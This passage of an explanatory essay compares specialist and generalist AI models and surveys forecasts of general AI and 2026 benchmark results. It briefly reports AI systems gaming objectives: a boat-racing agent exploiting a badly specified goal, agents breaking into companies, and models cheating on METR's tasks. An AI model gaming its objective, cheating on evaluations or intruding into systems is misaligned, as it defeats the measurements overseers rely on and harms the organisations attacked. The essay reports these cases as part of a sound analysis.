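The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He reviewed 70 years of research and found that methods that make good use of more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, programs that relied on massive search defeated programs built on what grandmasters know. Computing keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge has to be added by hand, as MYCIN's developers had discovered.

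Sutton's essay is about general methods, though people often take it as an argument for generalist models. DeepMind used one general method, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with almost no knowledge beyond the rules, but trained a separate player for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson in this sense. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein program, but still expect the program to do better if it learns only about proteins.

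General models have an initial cost advantage because many users can share the cost of training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes how developers could adapt one model to jobs as different as searching patient records and guiding a surgical robot. If training costs $500 million and 1,000 businesses split the cost equally, each pays $500,000. But a larger model costs more to run. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared a small model trained from scratch on clinical text with a larger general one that performed about as well. The small model's lower running costs would cover the cost of training it after about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At 1,000 tokens a note, that is 40 million patient notes, which is far too many for one hospital but feasible for a national health system.

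### Finance, programming and mathematics

Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and about half of its training text was financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published results with GPT-4's in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents.

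*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a similarly surprising result in medicine. A method called Medprompt enabled a general model to match or beat medically trained ones on standard tests without any further training. It showed the model solved examples of similar questions, had it write out its reasoning, and asked again with the answer options in a different order.

These results show that a company could get better answers by buying a generalist than by building its own specialist. Financial training may still be useful, because GPT-4 was also newer and almost certainly much larger, which could explain its lead.

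OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) gives a cleaner comparison, since one company built all the models. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training in programming and called the result o1-ioi. Staff also designed a procedure by hand in which the model wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, and other software grouped them, ranked them and chose up to 50 to submit.

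| System | Points at the 2024 olympiad | Rating on the contest site Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Not reported | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-designed procedure | 213 (362 if allowed 10,000 submissions per problem) | 2,214 |
| o3, a later and more general model | 396 | 2,724 |

A gold medal at the 2024 olympiad required about 360 points. OpenAI's researchers saw o3 work out one of the hand-designed tricks for itself, writing a slow but simple program to check its fast one. Specialisation had raised the rating by more than 500 points, and the next general model raised it by another 500. That gap isn't purely a result of generality, because o3 had also had more training by trial and error and attempted the 2024 problems after the event. But in 2025 OpenAI entered general reasoning models in the olympiad's online AI track, without training them for it, and they scored well enough for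 gold.

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad are more mixed. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the students' time limit. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

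Specialised provers had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems in 2025, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. Google had given its Gemini extra training on proofs and some tips for olympiad problems, so it wasn't a pure generalist. The specialists also kept one advantage, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, while a person has to read a proof written in English.

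### Medicine: equal size or best available?

Comparisons of medical and general models seem to contradict one another unless we distinguish whether medical training helps a model of a given size from whether the best available medical model beats the best general one.

Medical training usually helps models of a given size. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that clinical models outperformed general ones that used similar amounts of computing. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), open medical models beat general models of the same size on every test of clinical reasoning. Even GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at finding disease names in text, while the best specialised system scored 90.0.

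*BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 language models on 87 clinical tasks, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to developers starting from outdated general models, and partly to training text that came mostly from journals instead of patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found much the same for HIV care, except that Google's MedGemma-27B, a medical model, often came second. It cautions that the models also differed in age and size, so the result isn't evidence that medical training fails. The reason general models do better should matter to a developer deciding whether to train a new medical model, though it may not matter to a hospital choosing an existing one.

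Images have been harder for generalists. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, Bakhsh and Ageely (2026) gave seven general models radiology questions written for medical students. The models averaged 95.2% on text-only questions and 64.5% on questions with images. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 well behind specialised models on mammograms, though the specialised models had been trained and tested under different conditions. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. The most expensive model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest version of MedGemma.

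Specialised systems don't lead on every task, and their lead may not last. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that the leading general models were ahead at naming the disease on brain scans, while medical training mainly helped with routine scan details. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) reports that general models have begun to reach the specialist standard from the images themselves. Until 2024, giving these models the images had generally not improved their scores.

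### Two studies of medical assistants, with opposite results

OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature, and the company estimates that about 40% of American doctors use it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study, published in June 2026, in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public tests, marked by other AI models, and on 100 real questions from doctors, marked by 12 doctors. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, partly because general models may have seen the public tests in training. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, but they stand by their study and disclosures.

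A few weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer. The doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and its largest lead was in the quality of its sources.

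None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the survey. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors who didn't already use its product. Answer length may also have contributed to the lead, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

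In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of system that won. Oermann's real questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and most of Feng's came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to each, in which case both results could be correct. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

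That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on questions from one of the public tests on which the general models had scored higher in the NYU study. Both the systems and the marking method had changed between the studies. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

### Chess, proteins and weather

Outside language, specialised systems are still far ahead in some areas. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for general language models held by Google's Kaggle. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The best chess programs rate above 3,500. Taken literally, a gap of 2,300 points means the weaker side should expect to score about one point in 560,000 games. Later general models may play much better, but the gap to close is large, and a chess program can run on a phone.

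In protein structure and weather prediction, the relevant comparison is between narrower and broader specialised systems, and the broader ones have often done better. AlphaFold 3 (2024) covers DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and it predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than programs designed only for that task. Microsoft's Aurora was trained on many kinds of weather and climate data, then tuned for air pollution, waves and cyclones. In 2025 its developers reported that it outperformed the standard forecasts for each. The version of AIFS that outperformed ECMWF's wave model in 2026 predicts the atmosphere and the ocean surface together.

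This supports half of what Goldfeder and colleagues claim. Proteins and DNA obey the same chemistry, and wind causes waves, so in each pair, learning about one helps a model predict the other. Learning to do laundry has no such connection to proteins. None of these systems writes poetry or drafts contracts, and no evidence suggests that doing so would improve their predictions.

### Generalists that call specialists

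Specialised and generalist systems can be used together. A generalist model with access to a computer can run a chess program or AlphaFold and explain the result, which is roughly what Nilsson predicted in 1995.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 613 heart cases in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*. GPT-4o judged how likely a patient was to be admitted to hospital, for what reason and how seriously. Two small models, with 10 million and 46 million parameters, gave it written findings, one from the patient's heart ultrasound report and the other from the electrical trace. Its answers were scored on the same measure as the sepsis alarm, where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. GPT-4o averaged 67% alone, 75% with the ultrasound model, 73% with the electrical trace model and 80% with both. Replacing GPT-4o with any of five other generalists changed the combined score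 by no more than about three points, so adding the specialists mattered more than the choice of generalist.

The cases came mainly from one institution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might need less help. Combined systems can also require much more computation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than plain language models but used over ten times as many tokens.

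A related proposal is to build agents partly from small, specialised models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argue that most of an agent's steps are repetitive tasks, such as turning a request into a standard command. A company could record those steps, train a small model on each common type and keep a large model for the rest. They estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three existing agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost per call.

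Suppose a job takes 100 model calls, and small models handle 60 of them at a twentieth of the large model's price. The cost of the job falls by 57%. But if the small models average one mistake per 50 calls that the large model would not make, about 70% of jobs will contain at least one such mistake. The saving is worthwhile only if something catches those mistakes cheaply, such as a program that rejects badly formed commands.

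A system in which a generalist model directs small specialised models lacks the safety of a narrow system. Even if the small models are narrow, the generalist keeps all its usual abilities and gains better tools.

### What favours each kind

Specialised systems tend to outperform generalist models when the input is something other than ordinary language, such as atoms, air pressure or the pixels of a mammogram, and when there are many past cases with known answers. They also do well when the output always takes the same form. Finding disease names in text is a language task, but it has a fixed format and plenty of labelled examples, which may be why GPT-4 did so poorly at it.

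Generalist models tend to do better when people can state the problem in words, when requests vary and when the answer draws on several subjects. A question about a company's accounts takes arithmetic, accountancy and careful reading, and BloombergGPT's extra financial text helped with only part of that. Generalists also do better when examples are scarce, because they can use what they learned elsewhere.

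The tasks on which specialised systems lead change over time. Generalist models overtook them in programming contests within months, and may be doing the same in reading medical images. A specialist that falls behind on accuracy can still be worth using if it is cheap to run or its answers are easy to check. For example, a clinic that reads a million heart traces a year has good reason to keep a 46-million-parameter model that reads them nearly as well as the best generalist.

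## 2015 to 2026: forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Companies were choosing between specialist and generalist models for immediate work. The superintelligent agents that Bostrom and Russell worried about did not exist, and many AI researchers thought it was too early to worry about them. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

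A panel of researchers reached a similar view in 2016, in the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to soon.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, looked for data. In 2016 he asked fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, or 41% of those he asked:

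- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5% of the answers fell into that category. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

### Why a distant date might not justify waiting

Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's conclusion surprised him. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not danger. They wrote that by his logic people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change, and that his headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

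*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that included the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The forecast dates in the two surveys were fairly similar.

*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued for starting preparations at once because the research and international coordination would probably take several decades. There may also be little warning. Dafoe and Russell recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than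 24 hours later. Experts have also predicted advances too early, as Simon did in 1965.

Ng's comparison contains a better argument, that people can't usefully prepare for a technology they can't yet picture. Some early work did assume the wrong kind of machine. *The Off-Switch Game* assumed one with explicit beliefs about what a person wants, and developers don't build chatbots that way. But OpenAI described a boat-racing agent with a badly specified objective in the same year as Etzioni's poll, and researchers were studying the same fault in language models a decade later. The fellows Etzioni polled were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. Ng's comparison now looks weaker, because agents with badly specified objectives were breaking into companies by 2026.

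### How the AI Impacts surveys produce a date

AI Impacts has run the largest series of expert surveys. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, even if firms choose to keep their human workers.

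| Asked in | Researchers | 50% year for every task | 50% year for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | around 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers calculate these years from the survey answers, so no respondent has to name them. Some respondents say when they think the probability of general AI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others give probabilities for stated numbers of years ahead. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. If three people put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's 50% year even though two of the three strongly disagree.

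In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examines the judgement calls in both steps. Three answers leave most of a curve undetermined, so the analyst's choice of shape can change the result even when the answers stay the same.

The wording of the question matters far more. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet in the latest survey the date is 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and either could accurately be reported as when AI researchers expect machines to match people. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think the different definitions and phrasing contribute, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. One likely cause is that the occupation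 question follows others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about which job will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

Changes between surveys are more informative, because the questions stayed almost the same. In 2016, the forecast date for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was 45 years away, and by December 2024 it was 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 come from changed expectations. The largest revision came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released.

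All three revisions brought the date closer. If researchers had made full use of the evidence, their revisions should have moved the date later about as often as earlier, so this pattern suggests they were slow to update. But three revisions are not many, and the group surveyed also changed. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals a year later.

### Who answers, and what they say about extinction

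For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, so respondents answered before the agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

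Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. The organisers found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but they could compare only characteristics they knew about. People who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it.

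The survey also asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. A year later the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gives large numbers. If six people in ten say 5% and four say 35%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17%. Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests, since people like round numbers and a small shift can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%.

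When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Nobody can check these opinions against a record, because they concern something that has never happened. But they contradict the impression from Etzioni's poll that researchers who expect superintelligence late see no threat. The question sets no deadline, so a person can consistently expect general AI in 2060 and still put the risk at 20%.

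The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, which used a slightly altered version of the question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers.

### What a median leaves out

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues, gives more of the 2023 distribution. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task if science continued without disruption. Even a straight line between those points gives 10 + 40 × 8/20, or 26%, by 2035. This implies about a one-in-four chance of having 12 years or less to prepare, counting from 2023, which a reader who saw only the 2047 figure could miss.

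The occupation question shows this more clearly. The forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 93 years away, but a 10% chance by 2037. An insurer or a government would normally plan for a 10% chance of something that could cause great harm within 14 years, even if the median date was much later.

Averaging complicates this argument. A combined 10% could mean that every researcher sees a 10% chance, or that one in five sees a 50% chance and everyone else sees none. In the second case, the risk of early arrival depends entirely on whether a confident minority is right. But unless planners have a good reason to ignore that minority, the risk is still too large to leave out of their plans.

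### Panels and prediction sites in 2026

Newer forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
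| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and building a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its coding AI | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 to January 2030, depending on the author |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives forecasts of when general AI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave 2050, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 2047. Both dates would be later without that assumption. The median expert saw an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100, which implies roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The institute's experts expected large effects well before then,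 and the median expert thought AI would rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and about 1,900 people had answered this question. The forecast for a companion question about a "weakly general" system, which has easier tests, was August 2028. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between Metaculus and the expert panel. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet, but the panel's date is 17 years later. The word "every" sets a high standard, and the two groups probably also disagree about the pace of progress.

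A small poll in October 2026 shows how loosely researchers use the term "general AI". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five, and only 4% called it impossible. Yet 52% said general AI required a fundamental breakthrough. The first three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% must think that general AI needs a breakthrough and also that it is here or at most five years away. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they are far from the fellows' answers in 2016.

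### A forecast built on how much AI helps programmers

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved later, to 2028, before the scenario was published, but the group kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

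Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their main forecasting method in August 2026. The new method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI, and estimated that this gain was doubling every five months. He thought a company would prefer its AI to its programmers at a speed-up of about 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

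The starting speed-up is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey found an average of 4 times, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04 times, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With everything else unchanged, the forecast date is September 2027 using the first figure and April 2030 using the second. People also tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the assumption that a speed-up of 20 times would make programmers dispensable is untested because nobody has observed one. Lifland's range was wide, with a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

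### November 2026

The forecasts changed sharply three months later. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

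All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They defined this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods gave dates for its arrival ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to general AI, would arrive before 2028.

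Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. Several of the methods use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's figures for its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times. When a model gave a result less than a 4% chance and it occurred anyway, the model or the measurement may be wrong. When a forecast moves by years in a single season, its exact date deserves little confidence.

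Other forecasts moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, 2026) that a superhuman researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He thought plans should allow for both possibilities.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, drew the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He writes that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart predicted. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either had projected.

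Naam and METR could both be right. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, the company METR had assessed. AI could also speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks while people handle the long ones. The dispute is partly about whether this help quickly leads to AI that can do research without people, and figures from June to October can't settle that.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

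Forecasts of benchmark results are easier to check, and they have mostly been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

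Bengio and colleagues cite a later example. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of about 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also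 been too slow.

Vague company forecasts are harder to score. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to make that prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. Its author thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

The record is a good reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark sooner than most forecasters say, but it is a weaker guide to when general AI will arrive. A benchmark has a fixed set of problems with known answers, and developers can train models for that kind of problem. General AI must succeed at nearly everything, including work that nobody has turned into a test, so its arrival date depends on the hardest remaining tasks. A forecaster who expected AI to take far longer to master olympiad mathematics could still be right about those tasks. Bengio and colleagues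 note that experts disagree about whether the gains in reasoning will spread beyond mathematics and programming, where researchers have gathered most of the evidence.

The misses are also not independent, because most of them come from the same few years of unusually fast progress. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong on every benchmark it affected. Forecasts of general AI itself go back further, and those whose dates have passed, from Simon's onwards, predicted it too early.

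## What AI systems could and could not do by the end of 2026

Some researchers think general AI has already arrived, while others think it is decades away, partly because they define it differently. Whether the AI of 2026 counts as general depends heavily on which of three common definitions one uses.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from psychologists' research on human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, because neither could permanently learn anything from the people who used it. A high total can hide this gap, since a system with full marks for everything else would score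 90% and still be unable to remember from one day to the next how its employer wanted a job done.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, memory matters only if the work requires it, and the natural test is to give AI paid jobs. Much valuable work is physical, so a system that only uses a computer might never meet the literal definition.

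François Chollet, a software engineer who designs tests of machine reasoning, proposed a third definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten games to learn and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. We can therefore learn little about a model's intelligence from an exam result unless we know how much similar material its developers trained it on.

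### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego. They argue that sceptics ask more of machines than of people. Nobody is an expert in every subject, and people make silly mistakes, yet we still call them generally intelligent. They also cite an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and newer models that have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. They think we should infer intelligence from such results in a machine, as we would in a person.

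Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied with two co-authors that a system can do well on such tests by approximating the patterns in human answers. They argued that good scores therefore don't show that the system would cope with something unfamiliar.

Chen and his colleagues are right that nobody should have to be good at everything to count as intelligent. But the models they describe do not get better at a job over several months, as an ordinary new employee does. Whether AI had reached human level by early 2026 depends largely on whether the ability to improve this way is essential, and it is if general AI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

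### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizons try to capture how much work a model can do on its own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the times it can't measure. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours, and its 99% horizon is under ten minutes.

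A model's success rate can fall gradually as tasks get longer. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was that it would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 27 minutes. Length is only part of what makes a task hard, so models fail some short tasks and solve some long ones. The 80% figure is usually more relevant to a business, which still has to catch the one task in five that fails.

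The 50% horizon has risen very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above that unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough.

Suppose a model attempts four 24-hour tasks. If it solves one, the formula above (with k = 1 and no other data) gives a horizon of 8 hours. If it solves three, the horizon is 72 hours. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people for weeks of work to time them. Models that cheat have made the best scores even harder to interpret.

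A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two days. METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the code. In one comparison, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take an experienced colleague about one to three hours.

### Two benchmarks that fell in 2026

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI learns something new. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

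In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at once. Managing context matters in a long game because a model that loses track of its earlier experiments has to repeat them.

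The lower score is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with software that suits it. By either measure, AI went from failing almost completely to doing very well within six months. This is strong evidence of progress by Chollet's definition, but it isn't conclusive, because developers had known the format since March and could have practised on similar games. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is general AI.

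FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, also became saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the best models. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch later addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

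### Freelance projects, housework and learning on the job

AI did much worse on paid freelance work. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, which had taken professionals an average of about 29 hours each. When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators most often rejected work because it was poor or incomplete.

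Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks in GDPval, its own test of office work in 44 occupations. Both scores are now old, and the agents of late 2026 should do better on both tests. A typical GDPval task supplies the files and asks for one document or spreadsheet, while a freelance project may need dozens of parts that fit together, which may help explain the gap between the scores. An agent that gets each part right 95% of the time would finish only 21% of 30-part projects without a fault.

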